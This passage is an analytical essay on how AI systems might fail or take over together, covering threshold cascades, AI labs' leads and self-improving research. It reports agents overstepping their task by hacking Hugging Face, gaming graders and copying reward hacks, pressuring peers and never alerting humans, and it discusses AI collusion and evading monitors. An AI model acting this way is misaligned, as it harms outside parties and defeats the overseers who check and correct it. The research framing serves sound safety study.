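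Wei Dai suggested in a comment to Christiano that separate AI systems might merge into one agent. Two systems could build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals, then hand it their resources. They would no longer have to coordinate, because a single agent would make the decisions. However, each system would first need good evidence that the successor would pursue the agreed mixture.

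These mechanisms require different precautions. Closing the channels between systems would stop messages and most imitation, but copies that never communicate could still react the same way to the same war or file.

### Why a small difference can decide the outcome

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the standard model of this kind of cascade in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in a crowd has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts by breaking a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting.

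If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join, so the riot would end with one rioter. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, but anyone who judged them by what they did would call one violent and the other peaceful.

The same thing happens with less artificial crowds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and only the spread changes.

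| Standard deviation of the thresholds | People who end up rioting |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 |
| 12 | About 4 |
| 13 | Practically all 100 |

A wider spread puts a few more people at the low end, where riots start. When the spread reaches a point between 12 and 13, there are just enough of them to keep the riot growing until it reaches everyone else. The average person is no more inclined to riot than before.

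If AI systems behave like this, developers could learn little about how close a large population of them is to a cascade from years of good behaviour or from testing the average system. A new model that is slightly more likely to act before others could supply the low thresholds that were missing, making a cascade possible. Developers could also prevent a cascade by removing a small number of systems, if they knew which ones.

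If identical copies of an AI system would each misbehave only after at least five others had, none would start on its own. But if an accident or an attacker made five of them misbehave, all the rest would follow. Uniform systems could therefore look very stable and then fail completely.

### What holds systems back

Systems with incompatible goals may fight each other instead of cooperating. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several of its agents to work on the same code with slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage, even though the stakes were far lower than control of a country.

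Fear of moving first is another obstacle. Suppose there are ten equally powerful systems and a takeover needs at least six of them. A system considering joining then needs five of the other nine to join too. Suppose also that it defects once it thinks the chance of success is above 10%, as in the earlier illustration of an influence-seeking system's choice.

| Chance that each other system joins | Chance that at least five of the nine join | Behaviour |
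|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | Complies |
| 30% | 9.9% | Complies, but only just |
| 40% | 27% | Defects |

All ten systems face the same calculation, so each waits as long as it expects the others to wait. A public event that raised every system's estimate from 20% to 40% could make all ten defect at once. The table assumes that the other systems decide independently, which copies of one model would not do. A copy that decided to join would have good reason to expect the other copies to do the same. Fear of moving first therefore protects people least when one model runs most of the important systems.

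Some misaligned systems would have no reason to wait. Christiano said a system that only wanted to control its own computer for 30 seconds would cause a small local failure, whatever the other systems did. Systems like this would spread failures out over time.

A system could also inform on the others. If people reliably rewarded informers, perhaps by keeping them in use or giving them more resources, a system might gain more by informing than by joining. A large conspiracy would then be hard to keep secret. If each of 100 participants independently had a 2% chance of informing, the chance that nobody would inform is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With 700 participants, it is less than one in a million. But this calculation also assumes independence, and if one copy of a model won't inform, the others probably won't either.

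### The July 2026 incident

About 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and no agent is known to have informed a human. The most detailed public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

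OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The company meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of these agents were copies of one internal research model. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

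Agents kept inventing the same things separately. OpenAI replaced the shared software on 6 July, which erased the messages earlier agents had left there. By 8 July new agents had set up another message board, and about five hours later an agent that didn't know about it created what became the main board. This looks like the effect of shared weights, since copies of one model facing the same problem found the same solution independently.

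Communication then determined when they acted together. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and another confirmed it and posted it on the board. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% the same day, and agents that discovered the board during this period joined very quickly. At that stage, 533 agents were active on the board.

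Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the program that would score their work | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
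| Because another agent assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they all wanted the same thing, and only a minority cited an order or a wish to help. The message board explains why the agents acted within hours of each other.

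Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help others to cheat. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent with a very large remaining budget was reluctant but went ahead after deciding that its own prospects were probably close to nothing anyway. Many of the volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves, so they were giving up less than it appears. Even so, fear of moving first is a much weaker obstacle to mass defection if some agents will take the risk for the rest.

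The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was beyond its scope, but concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". Another refused to take part. A third used its access but avoided actions that could disrupt Hugging Face's machines. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to get access to data, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped the idea. Messages on the board could therefore discourage misconduct as well as encourage it, but they rarely discouraged it.

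A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of the agents did. Some thought reporting was not their job, others saw no easy way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead. OpenAI had given them neither a clear channel nor a reason to use one, so the incident doesn't show what would happen if informing were easy and well rewarded.

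### How far the incident can be generalised

The agents on the board were not a typical sample. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and most of the agents that found the board had accidentally been given one of these tasks. They found the board while looking for ways to cheat. Anderson suggests that they may have been easier to influence because the group gave them a justification for what they were already doing, which may also explain why none of them reported it. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most 6% of them used the board. Nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had found it.

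OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and made the models less likely to refuse requests involving hacking. It had trained agents to work under the direction of other agents. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training made them more willing to defer to the group. Ordinary deployments usually have more safeguards, but companies have strong commercial reasons to train agents to work in teams.

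The agents wanted to pass a test, and Anderson notes that they did not move on to anything more ambitious. He still expects future groups to be more ambitious than their average member, because an agent with a large goal needs more help and so has more reason to recruit others. He calls the evidence from the incident mixed. It fits his explanation of how groups form, since agents looked for others when they got stuck, but it doesn't show their goals growing afterwards.

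The investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves. Because there was far too much material to read, they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad facts of scale and timing are much more certain than the account of motives.

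Anthropic's models have also communicated in this way. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests.

### Experiments on copied cheating

The July incident combined shared weights, a common predicament, messages and imitation, so nobody can tell from it how much each contributed, but experiments can separate them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke an explicit rule by writing code specifically to pass the test.

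Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its copies worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record that labelled each piece of their teammates' code as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of this effect came from telling agents how their code would be judged. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence contained no example to copy, but agents apparently inferred from it that cheating would work.

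One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, so its results can serve as a rough measurement of Granovetter's thresholds.

| Model | Cheated after seeing none | Cheated after seeing one | Cheated after seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

On this reading, 44% of the Luna agents had a threshold of zero and about half had a threshold of one, so a team of Luna agents would almost certainly end with everyone cheating. About a third of the Terra agents still didn't cheat after seeing three cheats, so a cascade among them would be less complete. Claude Opus 5.5, tested separately, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. The 94% figure therefore describes one model, and a population with enough systems like Claude Opus 5.5 might limit a cascade.

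Rejecting the cheat reduced copying less than might be expected. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Whether a cheat was accepted doesn't fully explain the copying, because even a rejected cheat shows how to get past the test.

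Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and had the other planted agents stay silent. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. That comparison is weaker evidence than the others because, after the first round, Vaid no longer controlled which agents had cheating neighbours.

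Warnings from honest agents could stop cheating from spreading if they came before it had visibly succeeded. When a team's record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But when the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12%, compared with 30% when the honest agents said nothing.

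A Google DeepMind experiment shows how quickly that opportunity can pass. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working together on 71 open problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Some agents hesitated at first but gave in to competitive pressure. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) also describes agents outside the cheating group that tried to correct it. Vaid notes that they reported the cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it.

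### Turning together without a lasting hidden goal

Anderson argues that large groups of AI systems could turn suddenly without the lasting hidden aims that the revolt version of Christiano's scenario requires. A system may behave well in almost every situation but badly in one kind, for instance when it has an impossible task and a strong drive to score well. If many copies enter that kind of situation together, or one copy draws the others into it, they will all go wrong at about the same time.

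He describes two ways this could happen. Misbehaviour could pass from agent to agent, as it did in July. It could also come from a shared environment, such as a large body of code that many of a company's agents work on. A hidden trigger or a powerful idea in that code could affect all of them. If those agents were also building the company's next models or guarding its computers, one file could cause failures in several critical places at once.

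If one situation can misdirect every copy of a model, the copies could turn together even if safety tests show that the model has no consistent secret goal across many situations. Testing agents one at a time would also miss the problem. Luna agents cheated in 7% of cases when alone, but the same model cheated in 94% after seeing an accepted cheat. Anderson recommends that companies monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to respond to the same trigger.

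He also says that these correlated failures are less dangerous than coordinated scheming, because agents without a lasting goal have no reason to prepare before they turn and may stop when the situation changes. He cites a 2026 study of ideas spreading between agents, which found the risk easy to reduce at present, though he suspects that such studies have trouble simulating the ideas that would really spread. Anthropic has warned that agents could come to interact more with one another than with humans before people understand how to make those interactions go well.

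### Whether the safeguards would fail together

Developers often rely on several layers of protection, expecting one to work if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) illustrates how much this depends on the layers failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, the probability is 10%.

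Even a small overlap in the causes of failure removes most of the benefit of having several safeguards. Suppose each of ten safeguards still fails 10% of the time, but a tenth of those failures have a common cause that disables all ten. The chance that they all fail is then about 1%, which is 100 million times higher than with full independence. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness would barely reduce that chance.

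Dung and Mai examined seven methods of aligning AI and asked which of seven conditions might cause each one to fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, early deception by the model, collusion between AI systems, and tasks that are as hard to judge as to do.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
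| AI feedback | An AI system rates answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change patterns inside the model | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not act | 1, and 2 unclear |
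| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then train a stronger one on the results | 2 |

The first three methods fit easily into how companies already train models, and they share almost all their weaknesses. The last two have fewer weaknesses but would cost much more or produce less capable systems. With every method except Scientist AI, a model may learn to behave well in training and then behave dangerously in new situations.

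These counts are a matter of judgement, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. In their discussion, they also say that amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, although their table counts it as safe from both. The conditions are not equally likely, so a method with two weaknesses is not necessarily safer than one with five. A firmer conclusion is that companies with different models may depend on the same few methods, and so have less independent protection than one would expect from the number of companies.

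Human feedback and related methods may stop working once models do things that people can't judge. A smooth rise in capability could therefore make several safeguards fail within a short period at every company whose models had reached that level. These shared weaknesses only make the systems able to turn at about the same time, and something would still have to prompt them to do it.

### From cheating to seizing power

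Agents in Vaid's experiments risked almost nothing by cheating, because honest code would fail the test anyway, but an AI system could lose everything it had in a failed takeover. Systems should therefore need far better odds before they join, and many more of them should wait for others to go first. A takeover also has no close equivalent to the accepted label, which showed agents that the cheat had already worked, because nobody can be sure that a takeover has worked until it is nearly over. The closest thing would be a visible partial success, such as a system ignoring an order without consequences.

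Copying a cheat is also easier than joining a takeover. A teammate's code shows exactly what to do, but the systems that run a power grid, a bank and an army would each have to do something different. The agents in July divided up their work and chose coordinators, but they also got in each other's way. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody did. Another asked everyone to wait, but somebody overwrote its work anyway. The agents coordinated well enough to break into a company, but a group trying to keep control of a country would need to do much better.

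The experiments give mixed evidence on whether the behaviour would last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rules. By contrast, many of the agents in July kept going for days and passed their work on to successors. For a takeover to be permanent, agents would have to persist in this way long after the original task had ended.

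The speed and completeness with which copies of one model can follow each other is the lesson of the July incident that carries over best. The incident suggests that if a capable system found a way to gain power and showed that it worked, copies with similar goals could join it within hours, without planning it beforehand. This is good evidence against the assumption that separate systems will fail independently. It is much weaker evidence that any of them would want to take power, since the agents in the incident were only trying to pass a test.

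The way the attack ended is also a reason for caution. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The agents hadn't all abandoned the attack at once or turned on one another, and both remedies required people, or systems they controlled, to have power over the machines and accounts the agents were using.

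## How large are leads, and how much power do they give?

A company or country that leads in AI could take control by itself, without waiting for anyone else's systems to defect, but only if its lead were very large. By most measurements, the leaders were a few months ahead of their nearest rivals in late 2026.

### The gaps late in 2026

Open-weight models are the easiest to compare with the leaders, because anyone can download their weights and test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far behind an open model is by finding the first day when a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

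These gaps have not obviously grown. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its release in 2024 and 130 days for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which bears more directly on a takeover. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that figure for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute tested two other open models and found them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

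The leading companies are closer to one another. By 23 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied on Epoch AI's general index with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released less than eight weeks earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, against 166 for Gemini 4 Argon.

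Kimi's score suggests that China is about three months behind the United States in models, but the gap in hardware is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. However, Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

Outsiders know least about how far companies' internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) estimated this gap from a METR chart that included some of Anthropic's unreleased models. Two of them scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. This is weak evidence, because dprkay had to guess what the unnamed models were. A company could also keep its best model to itself for much longer.

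### What a gap in test scores leaves out

The measured size of a gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds open models 8 to 10 months behind when the test questions are private, but only 4 to 6 months when they are public. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, which may explain the difference. Old tests also stop distinguishing between new models, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses different benchmarks for different eras.

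Even the ranking can depend on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quotes another index, on which Kimi scored 55 in October and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra joint first that same day.

Most benchmarks measure how well a model does a task, but power also depends on how many copies its owner can run. If two countries have equally good models and one has seven times as many chips, that country can put roughly seven times as many AI workers on research, hacking or defence, even though both models would get the same test scores.

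A model can also be months behind and still be dangerous. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A leader that wanted to dominate the world would have to defend itself against rivals with such models, and a lead of several months would not make its own software safe.

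Finally, the same number of days can cover very different amounts of progress. If AI now improves twice as fast as in 2024, Kimi's 64-day lag represents nearly twice as large a gap in ability as Llama's 71-day lag did. Even so, present leads are far smaller than the one Kokotajlo guessed in 2019 would be needed for dominance, which was equivalent to 30 years of ordinary technological progress. A three-month lead would be that large only if technology advanced 120 times as fast as usual.

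### Whether the leading companies are speeding up

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

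Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

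METR guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

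A rival explanation, which doesn't involve help from AI, is that Anthropic may have benefited from the training technique behind reasoning models a year later than OpenAI did. These models learn through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work through problems at length. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic had no such speed-up until late 2025. If two separate causes had each doubled the pace, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

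Anthropic's unreleased models count somewhat against a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) says the public models alone could suggest that the Mythos model was a one-off improvement, after which progress continued at the old pace. He argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast also fits the data well, so part of the apparent acceleration could still be a jump.

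Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Output can grow much less than code because coding is only part of research. If coding makes up a fixed share s of research effort and nothing else has sped up, eight times the code multiplies total output by 8^s, which is 2 if coding is a third of the work and 2.8 if it is half. This holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old code.

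OpenAI's figures show a much sharper change, but in a narrower measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The better it predicts unseen text, the lower its loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

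Forum user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. In this view, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, while two years at the old rate would lower it by only 0.04. But the old rate includes the stalled years, so it understates normal progress, and a backlog could still explain much of the drop.

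In any case, loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that AI became useful seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Broader measures of capability show no matching break in OpenAI's progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch: models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

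Faster progress widens a lead only if it comes from work that rivals can't copy or buy, as Kokotajlo's distinction between an ideas lead and a clock-time lead implies. No published figure shows how much of any company's progress comes from its own secret research. Anthropic's redactions suggest it has findings worth hiding. But it also sells AI models that help with research, so rivals can buy some of the same help. And if nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's head start in reasoning lasted about a year before Anthropic caught up and overtook it.

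### When AI research feeds on itself

This could change if AI systems did all of the research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. If this feedback kept speeding up progress even without new hardware, the result would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. In a July 2026 piece for METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham consider whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

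A basic model shows what the answer depends on. Each improvement in software provides more researchers, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/r − 1)

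When r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress explodes. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows down.

Suppose two identical projects automate their research three months apart. They share nothing, and each needs 12 months for its first doubling. The table shows the ratio of the leader's software efficiency to the other project's.

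| Months since the leader began | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 31 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.7 |
| 38 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 40 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 17 |

The second project is always exactly three months behind. After a year, the leader's advantage is almost the same for all three values of r. But when r is 2, the advantage quadruples between months 38 and 40. An advantage that looks modest for three years could therefore become enormous in weeks, without any change in how the projects work.

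When r is 2, the model predicts infinite efficiency in month 41, which is impossible. Software must reach some limit before then, and if it reaches that limit early, the second project will catch up soon afterwards. Leaks would also shrink the gap.

Computing power is another likely limit, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments and better software doesn't supply more chips. If doubling the number of AI researchers with the same chips raised research output by 41% instead of 100%, then with r at 2, every doubling of efficiency would take as long as the last, and the leader's advantage would stay at 1.19. If extra researchers achieved nothing without extra chips, progress would slow down.

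New chips would loosen this limit. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But manufacturing and installing chips takes longer than copying software and is harder to hide. Rivals can also buy chips, unless a government stops them.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a tight limit on computing power, but outsiders can't judge how strong it is because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The doubled pace is only weak evidence about r, because a useful new tool could double the pace once, whereas an explosion would require the pace to keep rising. nostalgebraist sees roughly straight lines before and after each company's speed-up, which looks more like a single step, though the data are too sparse to rule out gradual acceleration.

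### What a lead could buy

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months could be enough to threaten a state. People already need AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. Cotra expects the same to happen with fraud, propaganda and drones, until every army depends on AI for protection against other armies' AI. If one company's systems then become much stronger than all others, nobody else's AI can defend against them, and the government has to rely on that company for protection from the company's own systems.

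Cotra thinks a company with a few months' lead has a good chance of pulling far ahead once AI matches human researchers. In the model above, this requires r above 1 even after accounting for the shortage of chips. It also requires the leader to rely mostly on its own discoveries, which is more plausible when its own AI systems make them. Her argument therefore fills part of the gap that Kokotajlo found in his own, but it depends on a feedback loop that nobody has yet shown to be strong enough.

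The leading company could sell its AI to the police and the army after training it to be loyal to the company, or it could keep the AI to itself and develop new weapons. A misaligned AI system could also exploit the dependence of the police and the army on AI. Cotra adds that misaligned systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate to disempower both governments even if their goals differed, in which case a large lead would be unnecessary.

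Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 of those percentage points, because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company.

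These numbers rest largely on gut feeling. They also depend on Torges's estimate that a country would have about a 70% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and he says a different figure could change the total significantly. Still, he has a good reason for treating states and companies differently, because a state that gains a technological lead already has an army, whereas a company has to obtain one.

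Turning a lead into power through economic weight is the slowest route, and it took about a decade even in Sytsma's simulations of self-improving AI. A government could still tax, regulate or take over a company growing that fast. One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried that nationalisation would give the executive branch too much control over AI.

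New weapons could be a faster route to power. Cotra finds it plausible that a company with exclusive use of a vast superintelligent workforce could soon threaten the US military. But the company would have to build the weapons as well as design them, and it would face the same physical bottlenecks that Steckler describes for an AI system.

Capturing a government requires the smallest lead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three dangers: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Only exclusive access depends directly on being ahead. A secret loyalty could work in a model no better than its rivals, as long as the government had already put that model in charge of important functions. A modest lead could help a company win the contracts for those functions, but its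 power would then come from the government's dependence on its AI rather than from the lead.

Cotra proposes two remedies. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, which would stop a leader from keeping its best automated researchers to itself. They would also have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone from secretly changing the models' loyalties. Both rules would need outside inspectors. She is less keen on keeping several companies at a similar level, because a tighter race would leave each one less time to make its AI safe.

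### Signs that a lead is widening

The usual charts of how many days one model trails another could miss a widening lead completely, as the second project's constant three-month lag shows. Other figures would be more revealing:

- the difference in ability between the best two companies' internal models, in points as well as in days
- how long companies use their best models before selling them
- whether each new generation of models speeds up research more than the last
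- how much of the leader's progress comes from work that rivals can't see or buy
- how much computing power each project devotes to research
- how many government and military functions depend on one company's models, and how quickly officials could switch to another

A rise in any one of these figures could have an innocent explanation. A longer delay before release might mean more careful safety testing, for example. It would be more worrying if the gap between internal models grew while the leader's research kept accelerating and the government relied more on the leader.

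Companies keep most of these numbers secret, and outside assessments can arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. With r at 2, the leader's advantage could grow from less than 3 times to 17 times in four months.

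## Do small failures bring correction in time?

An assessment that arrives months late can still help if nothing irreversible has happened by then. Many people find a gradual takeoff reassuring because they expect AI systems to fail in small ways before they can fail disastrously, and people to learn from the small failures. A warning shot is a failure serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to recover from.

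In a sudden takeoff, people may have no chance to recover from the first serious failure. Carlsmith allows that in a gradual one, AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure with increasingly severe results, and people might still contain the damage. Ngo adds that people tend to stop uses of technology that are bad for humanity. They don't always, but he expects an unprecedented harm to bring unprecedented support for preventing it.

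Governments have been much more careful with nuclear weapons than with fossil fuels. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments were discussing it by the late 1960s, but global warming is still unsolved. A nuclear war would quickly and obviously harm the people who started it, while fossil fuels make money at once and do most of their damage later, to other people. A warning about AI will probably work better if the harm comes soon, has a clear cause and falls partly on the developer.

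### How repairs can hide a danger

People may wait for a clear warning shot before they agree to an expensive response. But Christiano points out that if they are good at stopping small failures early, the medium-sized failures that would have warned them may never happen.

Suppose 100 small faults each have a 5% chance of growing into a medium-sized failure if nobody repairs them. The chance of at least one medium-sized failure is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If developers repair 98 of the faults in time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10%. The repairs are worth making, but a system that behaves well only because it is waiting for a chance to take power is as dangerous as before, and people are now much less likely to be warned by a medium-sized failure.

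Repairs can also delay a failure without preventing it. To correct an AI system, people must notice that it is misbehaving and then find a fix that works. The outcome depends on how long they can keep doing both as systems become more capable.

| Where repairs work | What people see | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| On all systems, however capable | Fewer and fewer failures | AI stays safe |
| On no systems | The same failures again and again | Pressure to slow down |
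| On weaker systems only | Fewer failures for several years | Growing trust, then a failure too large to repair |

The last case is the most dangerous, because each successful repair encourages people to deploy more systems and hand them more decisions. In one of Christiano's stories, a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results that match no real revenue. People respond to each scandal like this by improving oversight a little, never reconsidering automation itself, and these improvements work until the systems can control what their overseers see.

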